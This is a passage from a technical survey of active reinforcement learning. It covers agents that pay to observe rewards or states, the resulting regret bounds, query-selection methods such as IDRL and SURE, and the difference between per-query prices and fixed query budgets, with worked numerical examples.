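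Knowing exactly where every action leads can leave the problem of when to query rewards just as hard. In Schulze and Evans's Early Fork environment, the agent chooses between two paths at the start, and every action has a certain result. Suppose each path has five steps, each step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with an unknown probability, and the paths differ slightly in their average total reward. The agent knows where each path leads, but it still has to estimate the average reward at all five steps of each path to find out which path is better.

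The errors in those averages add up. If the agent queries each step of a five-step path n times, its estimate of the path's total reward has variance 5σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single reward. To match the precision of its estimate for a one-step path, it needs five times as many queries at each of the five steps, or 25 times as many in all. A ten-step path would need 100 times as many.

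### Why the fee raises regret to T^(2/3)

A better exploration rule could avoid the failures above, but some of the cost of paying to see rewards is unavoidable. As with the bandits of 2016, an agent needs about 1/Δ² observations to detect a gap of Δ between two actions. At a fee of c per observation, the total is about c/Δ². If observations are free, the agent loses only about 1/Δ in reward. An agent that ignores the gap can lose ΔT over T steps. The table compares these amounts for c = 1 and T = 1,000,000.

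| Gap Δ | Loss from ignoring it, ΔT | Fees to detect it, c/Δ² | Loss to detect it if rewards are free, 1/Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

A large gap Δ takes few queries to detect, and ignoring a tiny one loses little reward. For an agent that pays to see rewards, the worst gap is the one where the cost of detecting it, c/Δ², equals the reward lost by ignoring it, ΔT. That gap is Δ = (c/T)^(1/3), which is 0.01 here, and the regret is c^(1/3) × T^(2/3), or about 10,000. When seeing rewards is free, the worst gap is 0.001 and the regret is √T, or about 1,000.

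*Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) studies bandits in which the agent pays a fixed, known fee c to see the reward of the action it took. It proves that no algorithm can guarantee a regret that grows more slowly than c^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. The proof uses K coins, all fair except one that lands heads with probability (1 + ε)/2. After n paid observations, the chance of any event differs by at most ε√n from what it would be if all the coins were fair. With ε = (c/T)^(1/3), the agent needs on the order of (T/c)^(2/3) observations to find the biased coin reliably. It either pays for them or often plays a fair coin, losing ε/2 each time.

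The figure of 10,000 illustrates how regret grows and is not a prediction. The constants in the proof are small, and they are positive only when there are more than six coins. With 12 coins, c = 1 and T = 1,000,000, the guaranteed regret is about 680. Schur and colleagues later proved a bound of the same form for two or more arms, up to a logarithmic factor.

These results also concern the worst case, in which the gap shrinks as T grows. Schur and colleagues show that for a fixed gap Δ, the best achievable regret grows only in proportion to log T, but a fee c can still increase it greatly. With two arms, the coefficient of log T is proportional to the sum of (Δ + c)/Δ² for the worse arm and c/Δ² for the better one. For a gap of 0.1 and a fee of 1, this sum is 110 + 100 = 210, compared with 10 when rewards are free to see.

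Charging the learner to see rewards is enough to raise the growth of its worst-case regret from √T to T^(2/3), even if it can see a bad action's reward without taking that action. The learner in *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* can pay to see the reward of any arm without taking it, and its worst-case regret still grows as T^(2/3). *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) describes the same increase for a learner that sees its rewards for free but pays whenever it changes its action.

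Krueger and colleagues place the problem within *partial monitoring*, the general theory of learning when feedback may not include the reward. The theory sorts problems with two possible outcomes into four classes by how their worst-case regret grows with the number of rounds, T: trivial (zero regret), easy (√T), hard (T^(2/3)) and hopeless (T). Ordinary bandit problems are easy, but they become hard when the learner must pay to see rewards.

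### Paying to see the state

*Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs* (Nam, Fleming and Brunskill, 2021) studies agents that pay to find out which state they are in. One of its test problems simulates a patient with sepsis, who can be in any of 720 states. At each of five steps, the agent decides whether to give antibiotics, ventilation, and drugs that raise blood pressure. It also decides whether to pay for tests that reveal the patient's condition.

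A hidden state causes a different difficulty because it affects what happens next. A robot that leaves a tabletop ungraded still knows whether its sandpaper is fresh, so it can predict the results of its next action as well as before. An agent that doesn't know its state can't do this, and its uncertainty grows with each step. Suppose an agent on a long sheet of ice slides one square or two, with equal probability, whenever it tries to move. After three moves to the right without looking, it could be three to six squares from where it started. If a hole is five squares to the right of the start, the third move has a 3/8 chance of landing the agent in it.

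| | Paying to see a reward | Paying to see a state |
|---|---|---|
| What one payment reveals | one result, which may be luck | the exact state |
| How long the information lasts | as long as the reward probabilities stay the same | until chance moves the agent again |
| An agent that knows all the probabilities | never pays | may have to keep paying |

Krale and colleagues give a simple example of the last point. Without measuring, the agent's best action succeeds 80 per cent of the time and earns 0.8 on average. If the agent pays a fee c to measure, it can always choose the right action and earns 1 − c. Measuring is therefore worthwhile if the fee is below 0.2, however often the agent has faced the choice before. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) separates this benefit, choosing the next action, from learning how the environment works, which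 is the only one of the two that a reward query can provide.

In the sepsis problem, Nam and colleagues' most successful method paid to see the state at every step for 1,000 simulated patients, then used what it had learned to plan when to test. With a test cost of 0.1, its final policy scored 0.754 after fees. A method that kept testing at every step scored 0.492, and keeping the patient alive without discharging them would score 0.693. Active reinforcement learning counts all fees paid while learning, but these scores leave out the fees from the first 1,000 patients, and the researchers acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee ignores such costs too.

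Krale and colleagues proposed a rule called *act-then-measure*. The agent chooses its action as if it will see the next state for free, and only then decides whether to pay to see it. This saves a lot of computation, but it can lead the agent to choose a route that is good only if measurements are free. For example, the agent may pass through two similar-looking states that need different actions, when a slightly worse route would need no measurements.

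The rule provably loses at most the discounted cost of measuring at every step. With a measuring cost of c = 0.05 and a discount factor of γ = 0.95, this loss could reach 1 over a long run, which is the whole reward for crossing the frozen lake in the tests. In practice the rule did much better than this bound. On a small lake where moves sometimes went two squares, the simpler version of the method averaged 0.75 after measuring costs, against about 0.4 for each of two earlier methods. On a lake where the agent often slipped sideways, no method scored above 0.04.

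Optimism can work well when the agent pays to see states. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (Ryabchenko and Mou, 2025) gives an optimistic method for a class of problems that includes this one. The method's regret over K episodes grows only as √K, provided that the agent already has a good enough estimate of how states change between observations. This is consistent with the T^(2/3) result because regret is measured against a different policy in each case. Ryabchenko and Mou compare their agent with the best policy that faces the same limits on what it can see, so any fees that policy pays for observations don't count as regret. When the agent pays to see rewards, it is compared with a policy that never needs to query, so every fee counts.

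### Adding a separate query rule

Optimism and Thompson sampling can still choose the actions if a separate method decides when to query. Once the agent sees some rewards, its estimates change and the usual methods work again. The heuristics of 2016 and 2018 follow this pattern, including the rule that queries each state and action on its first N visits. When Schulze and Evans combined that rule with Q-learning, they also stopped the agent from choosing an action for random exploration in a state where it had already used its N queries on that action. Exploring the action again would have given up reward without showing the agent the action's own reward.

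Tucker and colleagues found a way to choose the number of queries in a bandit. Suppose that a standard algorithm loses at most K√n in its first n steps when it sees every reward, where K is now a constant that depends on the algorithm. The average loss per step is then K/√n. If the agent stops querying after n steps, and does no worse per step from then on, its total cost is at most

cn + TK/√n.

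This bound is lowest when n = (TK/2c)^(2/3). With K = 1, c = 1 and T = 1,000,000, the agent should query for about 6,300 steps, and its total cost is at most about 18,900. The bound grows as slowly as possible in c and T. Tucker and colleagues say that the condition on later losses holds for UCB and Thompson sampling, but not for most methods that explore for a fixed period and then commit to one action.

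This rule, *Fixed-N*, requests the same number of grades whether the actions are easy or hard to tell apart. Their *Worth-it-Width* rule adjusts the number according to the grades received. It keeps a range of plausible values for each action, and stops querying when one action is clearly better or when the largest plausible gap is too small to be worth resolving. With two actions, c = 1, T = 1,000,000 and a 5 per cent allowance for error, it ignores gaps below about 0.05. This threshold is higher than the 0.01 in the rough calculation because the rule requires more certainty.

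A third rule, *Delta Max Regret*, computes an upper bound on the agent's future regret, and the agent queries if one more observation would lower that bound by more than c. With K = 1 and a million steps left, an observation lowers the bound by about 16 after 1,000 queries, but by only 0.5 after 10,000. Like earlier one-step rules, this one looks only one query ahead. Under those rules, an observation had no value if it couldn't change the agent's choice. Under Delta Max Regret it still has value, because each observation lowers the bound even if the preferred action stays the same.

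In tests on two-armed bandits with a fee of 1 per query, neither Delta Max Regret nor the mind-changing cost heuristic always performed better. The mind-changing cost heuristic stopped querying sooner and chose the wrong arm more often. It did better when the gap between the arms was small or the run was short, because choosing the wrong arm then lost little reward.

Delta Max Regret can also account for the situation in which the agent chooses. Tucker and colleagues tested this on records from the Yahoo! front page, where the agent picked one of 20 articles for each reader. Over 1,000 steps, Delta Max Regret did as well as a model that had trained on all the available data without paying any fees. Fixed-N did poorly because it bought more observations than it needed.

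Schur and colleagues let the observation fee vary between actions. Their method can learn about an expensive action by querying cheaper ones with similar rewards. When they raised the fee for a single action, their method's regret hardly changed, while the regret of Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width grew. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the older rules assume one fee for all actions and the researchers set it to the highest fee.

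Most of these rules decide only whether to look at the result of an action that a standard method has already chosen. Adding such a rule to Thompson sampling wouldn't help with the extra action in Russo and colleagues' example, because the agent would never take that action and so could never query its result.

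## 2021: asking only about rewards that decide between policies

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that can ask about any state, including ones that its exploration method would never visit. The agent can act in its environment much more easily than it can question an expert. The expert might give the reward of a single state, rate a short clip of behaviour or say which of two clips is better. Only the agent's final policy is judged, so bad behaviour during learning doesn't count against it. The method, IDRL, aims to find a good policy with few queries, even if the agent stays quite wrong about rewards that don't affect which policy it chooses.

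The paper's opening example is a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. It can make four moves on a map with a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes could be the best. The robot would pick up the cherry on both and the pear on neither, so it needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A robot that tried to learn every reward equally well would ask about all four.

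### Which rewards a choice depends on

The expected return of a policy π is its expected visits to each state multiplied by the reward there:

G(π) = Σₛ f_π(s) × r(s).

Here f_π(s) is the expected number of times π visits state s, with later visits discounted. The agent can estimate it by running π, without any queries. For two policies, the difference in return is

G(π₁) − G(π₂) = Σₛ [f₁(s) − f₂(s)] × r(s).

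If two policies visit a state equally often, its reward doesn't affect which policy is better. The reward of an unavoidable state is therefore irrelevant to comparing any two policies. The cherry's reward is irrelevant only because both routes worth considering go past it.

### How IDRL chooses a query

The basic version of IDRL represents the agent's belief about rewards with a Gaussian process, as in the 2014 robot hand experiment. A Gaussian process treats the rewards of any group of states as jointly normal. Each reward has a mean and a variance, and each pair of rewards has a covariance, which determines how much a query about one reveals about the other. The designer sets the covariances through a function called the *kernel*. In one experiment, the kernel links two squares of a grid only if they hold the same kind of object, so a query about one apple gives information about every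 apple.

A weighted sum of jointly normal rewards is also normal, so the agent can calculate the exact variance of the difference between two policies' returns. *Information gain* is the expected fall in uncertainty about some quantity after a query. If a query reduces the variance of a normal belief from σ² to τ², the gain is ½ log₂(σ²/τ²) bits, so halving the variance gives half a bit. The most informative query is the one that leaves the smallest variance.

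IDRL repeats the following steps.

1. It draws several reward functions from its belief and finds the best policy for each. These policies are the candidates. Most of the Gaussian process experiments used five.
2. It finds the pair of candidates whose difference in return has the highest variance.
3. It picks the query with the highest information gain about that difference.
4. It puts the query to the expert and updates its belief.

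After the last query, the agent adopts the best policy for its mean estimates of the rewards.

The agent first uses Thompson sampling to generate policies to compare. A policy is a candidate only if it is best under some sampled reward function, so the agent rarely uses queries on policies that are almost certainly bad. Lindner and colleagues considered choosing queries to identify the best policy, regardless of how much better it is, but the agent would then have to keep a probability for every possible policy and might waste queries separating two policies with almost the same return.

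### An example with three states

Suppose two policies both pass through state A, and then one goes to B and the other to C. Each policy visits its two states once. The agent's beliefs about the three rewards are independent, with a variance of 100 for A and 1 each for B and C.

The difference in return is r(B) − r(C), which has variance 1 + 1 = 2. An exact answer about B or C reduces this variance to 1, a gain of half a bit, and knowing both shows which policy is better. *Uncertainty sampling*, which asks about the most uncertain reward, would choose A, even though an exact answer about A gives no information about the difference.

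Noisy answers make uncertainty sampling much worse. If each answer has a noise variance of 10, the method queries A ten times before A's variance falls below 1 and it queries B or C.

An agent that tried to learn each policy's return would make the same mistake, because each return has a variance of 101 and A accounts for 100 of it. IDRL doesn't ask about A because it considers only the difference between the returns.

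The result also depends on the beliefs being independent. If the rewards of A and B had a correlation of 0.5, an exact answer about A would reduce the variance of the difference from 2 to 1.75. Asking about A would then help somewhat, though asking about B would still help more.

IDRL looks only one query ahead, but it avoids one failure of the earlier one-step rules. In the two-stage way of making tables, those rules assign no value to learning about the first stage alone. But the answer reduces the entropy of the difference between the new way and the old one from 1.5 bits to 1. If both ways are among the candidates, IDRL therefore assigns value to asking about the first stage, and can ask about the second one next.

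### The experiments

Lindner and colleagues used simulated experts throughout. They compared IDRL with random queries and with up to four other rules, depending on the kind of query:

- *information gain on the reward*, a form of uncertainty sampling;
- *expected improvement*, which looks for a higher reward than any seen so far;
- *expected policy divergence*, a 2015 rule by the robot-hand researchers, which makes the query that should change the current policy most;
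- *maximum regret*, which compares two policies that each do badly under the rewards that favour the other.

In the smallest environments, the agent asked for the reward of a single state or a comparison of two states. One of these environments, Junction, resembles Late Fork. After 15 unavoidable states, the agent chooses one of two paths and wanders along it. Every reward on one path is 0.8, while rewards on the other reach 0.91 but average about 0.62, so looking for the highest reward is the wrong approach. On Junction and on 10 × 10 grids with 20 objects, IDRL found better policies with fewer queries than competing methods, although its reward estimates were usually less accurate over the whole environment.

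In a driving simulator, the agent asked for comparisons of whole drives along a three-lane road. IDRL again did best, but choosing queries by information gain on the reward did almost as well.

The largest gains came in a corridor of 13 cells, where a simulated robot had to go to a goal cell and stop. The expert rated clips of movement. The table gives the regret after 20 queries for two robot bodies. Regret here is how far the final policy's return falls short of the best return, excluding query costs.

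| Method | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain on the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, updated twice | 5.1 | 8 |
| IDRL, updated once, at the start | 7.6 | 12 |

The other rules selected clips for queries from the whole corridor. IDRL first selected clips near the robot's starting point, then clips further along as its policies learned to move.

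Updating the candidates matters because, in a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, the variance left after a query depends on what was queried, not on the answer. If the candidates never change, the answers can't affect later queries, so the agent could choose every query in advance. Even so, IDRL's fixed list of queries did better than the other three rules.

For harder movement tasks, Lindner and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network and approximated the belief about its last-layer weights with a normal distribution. The agent received 1,400 comparisons of clips in each of eight tasks. IDRL learned faster than the other methods on average, but it did worse than random queries on a few tasks, including HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot learns to run. The HalfCheetah result is discouraging because that was the only task on which the researchers had tuned their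 settings.

### Computing time and modelling errors

Generating candidates is slow because the agent has to find a good policy for each sampled reward function. A corridor run took about 40 hours with IDRL and two or three with the other rules. Updating the candidates only once reduced IDRL's time to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant. On the harder tasks, IDRL took about 80 hours and the other rules about 20. The extra computing may be worthwhile if an expert's time is expensive, but the agent must also be able to train freely in the environment, which isn't possible in a medical trial.

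Errors in the reward model can prevent the agent from making a useful query. If the kernel implies that B and C must have the same reward, the difference between the two policies has zero variance. The agent will then never ask about either state to choose between the policies, even if the true rewards are very different.

Skipping irrelevant rewards can also cause trouble if the environment changes. If a new route opened that avoided A, the agent would need to know A's reward but would have learned nothing about it. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may be a poor way to learn a reward model for use in other environments.

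### When to stop asking

IDRL stops after a fixed number of queries or when it meets a convergence criterion. It has no rule for deciding whether the next answer is worth the query cost, and information gain alone can't provide one.

In the example with three states, if B and C have the same mean reward, an exact answer about B raises the expected reward by about 0.40 each time the agent runs its chosen policy. If B's mean is 3 higher than C's, the agent will almost certainly choose B anyway, and the answer adds only about 0.0004 per run. The information gain is half a bit in both cases. With a fee of 0.3, the query recovers the fee in a single run if the means are equal, but takes nearly 800 runs if they differ by 3.

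Thompson sampling gives some protection. With a difference of 3, C beats B in only 1.7 per cent of draws, so there is about an 8 per cent chance that five draws include one that favours C. Otherwise all five candidates are the same policy and no query has any information gain. The agent could stop when this happens, but its decision would then depend on the random draws and not on the fee.

*Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) subtracts the cost of each experiment from the information gained to find the best time to stop. This works if the experimenter can put a value on information for its own sake. An agent that maximizes reward would need a different exchange rate for each query, because half a bit of information can be worth 0.40 in reward for one query and 0.0004 for another.

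### Choosing which recorded rewards to label

Later researchers have applied similar ideas to recorded data that includes the agent's past behaviour but not the rewards. In *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025), Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues ask which states an expert should label when the budget covers only some of them. Their learner treats every missing reward as zero.

There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 of 100 states to label, so testing every set is impractical. A greedy method adds one state at a time, choosing the one that most improves the resulting policy. It needs fewer than 1,000 tests here, and Chaudhari and colleagues found that it often came close to the best set. However, each test requires the true return of a newly trained policy, which is itself a form of feedback and may be hard to obtain. The most useful labels either kept the agent on the best route or helped it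 recover after leaving it.

Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, instead use the labels to train a reward model, which fills in the missing rewards. They prove a limit on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one. Labels can reduce only the part of this limit that grows with the model's uncertainty about rewards where the best policy goes. The rest depends only on the recorded behaviour.

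Since nobody knows the best policy in advance, their method, SURE, scores each recorded step by

ρ × σ²/(1 + σ²).

Here σ² measures the model's uncertainty about the reward. The weight ρ is higher for steps from which the current policy tends to reach states currently estimated to be valuable. A small part of ρ depends instead on how common the step is in the data, in case those estimates are wrong.

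Unlike IDRL, SURE doesn't compare policies. It is based on a limit that includes uncertainty about every state on the best route, even a state that all routes share. In the three-state example, most of that uncertainty would come from A, so SURE could use labels on A's reward, which can't affect the choice.

SURE nevertheless needed fewer labels than IDRL in tests on recorded data. The table shows the share of states each method had to label to reach 95 per cent of the return the learner achieved with every reward labelled.

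| Data | SURE | IDRL | Uncertainty only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 0.32% | 1.96% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 0.64% | 2.79% | 2.88% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.71% | 6.18% | 2.49% | 7.06% |

The maze results support the idea behind IDRL, which needed far fewer labels there than uncertainty sampling. Zhang and colleagues attribute IDRL's poor result on HalfCheetah to unreliable estimates of the policies' returns. Because they were working with recorded data, they had to use these estimates in place of IDRL's trial runs, so the original method might have done better. SURE's own advantage on HalfCheetah was much smaller at a lower target. It labelled 0.30 per cent of the states to reach 80 per cent of the full return, compared with 0.36 per cent for random labelling.

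SURE took about 5 per cent longer to run than IDRL. On the large maze, SURE reached 90 per cent of the full return with about a thirtieth of the labels that random labelling needed, but it used about 20 times as much computing. The extra computing is worthwhile if labels are expensive enough, but SURE's score doesn't include the price of a label.

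## 2021: a price per query or a fixed budget

Chaudhari and colleagues give their learner a fixed number of labels, as do Zhang and colleagues. Krueger and colleagues instead let the agent ask as often as it likes and charge a fee for each query. Both approaches save an expert's time, but they are different problems. *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) studied bandits with paid observations and also a problem with a fixed limit, in which the learner can consult only M of N advisers in each round.

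### The two objectives

Suppose there are T steps and no discounting. With a price, the agent maximises

E[ Σₜ (rₜ − c·qₜ) ].

With a *query budget* of B, it maximises

E[ Σₜ rₜ ], subject to Σₜ qₜ ≤ B in every run.

(Discounting would complicate the comparison. A later fee would count for less, but a later query would still use up a whole unit of the budget.)

An agent with a budget has to plan differently when it has one query left than when it has ten. Its planning state is therefore (s, b, k), where k is the number of queries left, and the Bellman equation becomes

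V(s, b, k) = max over (a, q) with q ≤ k of { E_b[r(s, a)] + E[V(s′, b′, k − q)] }.

As before, V also depends on the number of steps left. The equation contains no fee, but a query still has a cost, because it leaves the agent with k − 1 queries. Let b₁ be the next belief if the agent sees the reward and b₀ the next belief if it doesn't. For a given action, querying is better if

E[V(s′, b₁, k−1)] − E[V(s′, b₀, k−1)] > E[V(s′, b₀, k)] − E[V(s′, b₀, k−1)].

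The left-hand side is the value of the answer. The right-hand side, which replaces c, is what the agent could gain by saving the query for later.

Other researchers have used the same method for other scarce resources. In *Timing is Everything* (2022), Mguni, Sootla and colleagues study an agent that pays for each action, then one that can take at most n actions. For the second agent, they add the number of actions left to the state and prove that a Bellman equation still holds. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) adds the amount of damage an agent may still suffer. In *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), a policy trained with one safety budget could also work with others, because the budget is part of the starting state. Likewise, an agent that has solved the equation above for four queries has also solved it for fewer, whereas an agent that pays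 a fee has to solve its problem again whenever the fee changes.

### Why the price of using a query changes

Suppose the sanding robot gets a new kind of job each day, and can tell in the morning how much a grade for that job would be worth. The value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and a grade for one job is no help with another. On the last day, the robot should use any query it has left, which will be worth 0.5 on average. If it has one query on the day before, it should therefore use it only for a grade worth more than 0.5. Working backwards in this way gives the lowest value at which a query is worth using:

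| Days left after today | One query left | Two queries left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.742 | 0.579 |
| 3 | 0.695 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two queries and five days, the price starts at 0.579. If the robot uses a query today, the price rises to 0.695 tomorrow because only one query is left. If it doesn't, the price falls to 0.5 because the robot has fewer days left to use both.

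A fixed price can't adjust like this. At a price of 0.6, the robot would make two queries on average over the five days, but more than two about 32 per cent of the time.

For long horizons, simple rules can approximate the changing price. *Uniformly bounded regret in the multi-secretary problem* (2017) studies an employer who must accept or reject candidates one at a time. Its rule sets the standard by dividing the number of places left by the number of candidates still to come, and its shortfall stays below a constant however many candidates there are. A similar rule would have the robot request grades worth more than 1 − k/n, where k is the number of queries left and n is the number of days left, including today. With two queries and five days, this gives 0.6, close to the exact 0.579. *Logarithmic regret in the dynamic and stochastic knapsack problem with equal rewards* (Arlotto and Xie,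 2018) also recalculates its threshold from the remaining capacity. These rules suit problems where one choice doesn't affect the value of the next, but in active reinforcement learning each grade can change what later grades are worth.

### Turning a budget into a price

Planning with k in the state takes more work, so it is tempting to replace the budget with a fee. The standard tool is a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ. The agent maximises

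R(π) − λ·(N(π) − B),

where R(π) is the expected reward of policy π and N(π) is its expected number of queries. Since λB is a constant, this is the objective with a price of λ per query.

Everett showed in 1963 that this works for any problem of dividing limited resources, as Brooks and Geoffrion explain in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*. Suppose the best policy at a price of λ per query makes N queries on average. Another policy that makes no more queries on average also pays no more in fees. If it earned more reward, it would have a higher net total, and the first policy would not be the best. The first policy therefore earns at least as much reward as any policy that averages at most N queries. If N equals the budget, the first policy solves the problem with an average budget.

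When each extra query is worth less than the one before, the price λ lies between the value of the last query the budget allows and the value of one more. The designer can find it by trial and error, raising the price when the agent makes too many queries and lowering it when the agent makes too few.

### When no price gives the right number

Everett's abstract for *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* warns that the method may not find a solution. Suppose that 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 queries are worth 0, 1, 6, 8 and 9. The second query is worth more than the first, as it was for the risky action that needed two successes. Subtracting λ for each query gives the best number at each price:

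| Price per query | Best number of queries |
|---|---|
| below 1 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 | 3 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 |
| above 3 | 0 |

No price leads the agent to make exactly one query. One query is better than none only if the price is below 1, but at any price below 5, two queries are better than one. An agent with a budget of one query can make that query and gain 1. If the designer replaces the budget with a price, the agent either makes no queries and gains nothing or makes at least two and exceeds the original budget.

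On a graph of value against number of queries, the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 6) passes well above (1, 1). A fixed price per query can't find a point that lies below a line between two others. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe the same problem in training neural networks with fixed penalties. In one of their examples, every penalty either leaves the solution above the limit or pushes it much further below than necessary.

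Such gaps don't arise if the value is *concave* in the budget, meaning each further query adds no more than the last. *Welfare Maximization Algorithm for Solving Budget-Constrained Multi-Component POMDPs* (2023) proves concavity for a related problem, but only when the agent sees the whole state and every action has a deterministic result. An agent that must query to learn about its rewards doesn't meet those conditions.

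### What randomising repairs

The agent could toss a coin before each run, making two queries on heads and none on tails. It would average one query and a gain of 3 per run, compared with a gain of 1 from making one query every time. By changing the odds, it could achieve any average on the straight line between the results for no queries and two queries.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that this works in general when the limits apply to averages. The *duality gap* is the difference between the best result within the limits and the bound obtained by choosing the best multiplier. It is zero because mixing two policies mixes their rewards and resource use in the same proportions. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that some policy stays strictly within the limits. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization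 for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that the gap can be above zero for an agent that plans for the worst of several possible environments instead of averaging over them.

But the coin doesn't help if the agent may never make more than one query in a run, because the agent would break that limit half the time. Pooling the budget can help. A manager with 100 queries for 100 workshops could give two queries each to 50 workshops and none to the rest, for a total gain of 300 instead of the 100 from giving every workshop one query. If each workshop tossed its own coin, together they would exceed the budget about 46 per cent of the time.

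Even when only the average matters, the right price doesn't tell the agent how to randomise. At a price of exactly 3, making two queries and making none are equally good, and so is any mixture of the two. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difficulty with an agent that has to divide its time between several places. Their solution is to keep adjusting the multiplier while the agent works, and to train a policy that takes the current multiplier as part of its state. For queries, the update after each run would be

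λ ← max{ 0, λ + η·(queries made − B) },

where η sets the size of the adjustment. With B = 1, η = 0.2 and a starting price of 2.9, the agent makes two queries and the price rises to 3.1. It then makes none and the price falls back to 2.9. The agent keeps alternating and averages exactly one query per run, although no single price would have produced that average.

### Confidence-budget matching

In *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*, Yonathan Efroni, Nadav Merlis, Aadirupa Saha and Shie Mannor study budgets that can grow while the agent works. The budget B(t) is the total number of queries allowed up to round t, so unused queries carry over. It never decreases, but the agent doesn't know how much it will grow. Regret here includes only lost reward, since queries have no fee.

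A simple approach is to query whenever the budget allows. When the agent can't query, it follows a policy picked at random from those it used in earlier rounds where it did query. Efroni and colleagues prove that this works well if the budget is set in advance and the situations the agent faces arise at random.

It can fail badly if the budget and the situations are linked. Suppose the workshop sands pine on half its days and oak on the others, and gets a voucher for one free grade on each pine day. A robot that uses each voucher immediately will grade only pine and learn nothing about oak. In a similar example, Efroni and colleagues show that the agent's regret is at least T/4, even though its query budget covers half the rounds on average.

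Their alternative, *confidence-budget matching* or CBM, saves queries for actions that are still uncertain. An optimistic algorithm chooses the action, and a separate rule decides whether to query it. The algorithm keeps a *confidence interval* for each action, a range that very probably contains its average reward. The agent queries if

width of the chosen action's interval ≥ α / √B(t).

For a bandit with A actions, α is proportional to √A, ignoring logarithmic factors. The width is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has queried that action. Squaring both sides shows that the agent queries as long as n is below about B(t)/A, so each action gets an equal share of the budget. If the robot treats each combination of two woods and two sanding methods as a separate action, then after 40 vouchers it has used at most about ten on each, so it has kept at least 20 for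 oak.

With the paper's exact constants, the rule is much more cautious. It stops querying at B(t)/(16A), which would leave more than nine-tenths of a large budget unused. This doesn't affect how the regret bound grows, but anyone using the rule would probably want to lower the threshold.

### Why the rule works

The agent never runs out of queries because no action can use more than its share. The regret bound follows from optimism, which means choosing the action whose interval has the highest upper end. Suppose the chosen action's interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8. If all the intervals are correct, the best action is worth at most 0.8 and the chosen one at least 0.6, so the agent loses at most 0.2, the width of the interval.

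When the agent queries, the interval shrinks, and the losses add up to about √(AT), as in an ordinary bandit. When it doesn't query, the rule guarantees that the width, and therefore the loss, is below α/√B(t). The total regret is at most about

√(AT) + √A × Σₜ 1/√B(t),

again leaving aside logarithmic factors. For a fixed number of actions, the bound depends on how the budget arrives:

| Budget | Growth of regret |
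|---|---|
| a fraction ε of the rounds so far | √(T/ε) |
| B₀ more queries every N rounds | √(TN/B₀) |
| t^p, with p between 0 and 1 | T^(1−p/2) |
| B₀ queries at the start | T/√B₀ |
| B₀ queries at the very end | T |

If the agent can query in a quarter of the rounds, the regret bound is only about twice as high as with a query every round. The paper also proves lower bounds that match the upper bounds to within logarithmic factors. In the worst case, regret wouldn't grow more slowly if the agent knew its future budget or if the query limit applied only on average, although an average limit tripled the gain in the coin example.

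*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) finds a similar pattern for a learner that chooses which language model should answer each prompt. With feedback on m of T rounds, the learner's regret bound is √(T/m) times the bound with full feedback, so feedback on one round in 25 makes the bound five times as high. Feedback at regular intervals gives the best dependence on m.

### One reward per episode

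In a Markov decision process, the agent completes an episode of H steps and can then query the reward of any step it took. For S states, A actions and T episodes, Efroni and colleagues prove a regret bound whose main terms are

√(SAH³T) + Σₜ √(LH²/B(t)).

L is the number of combinations of state, action and step with nonzero expected reward, and is at most SAH. The first term is the regret of an agent that sees every reward, and the second is the extra regret from the budget.

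If B(t) = t, the agent can query one reward per episode, and the second term is at most about 2√(SAH³T). An agent with episodes of 100 steps can then see one reward in 100, and its regret will grow at the same rate as if it saw them all. If most rewards are zero, it needs even fewer queries. For example, 10 states, two actions and five steps give 100 combinations. If at most five of these have non-zero rewards, one query every 20 episodes is enough, provided the agent knows this limit in advance.

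These results are consistent with the T^(2/3) regret of agents that pay a fee, because their regret leaves out the cost of queries. With one query per episode and a fee of 1, the queries would cost a million over a million episodes, which in many problems is far more than the reward they could save.

### Which model suits which expert

A price suits experts who charge per label. Unlike a budget, it gives the agent a reason to stop when further queries aren't worth paying for. In the example with values of 0, 1, 6, 8 and 9, an agent with a budget of four would use all four queries, although the last adds only 1. If each label costs 1.5, the agent should stop after three. A price also helps divide an expert's time among several agents, because an agent with little to learn leaves more time for the others.

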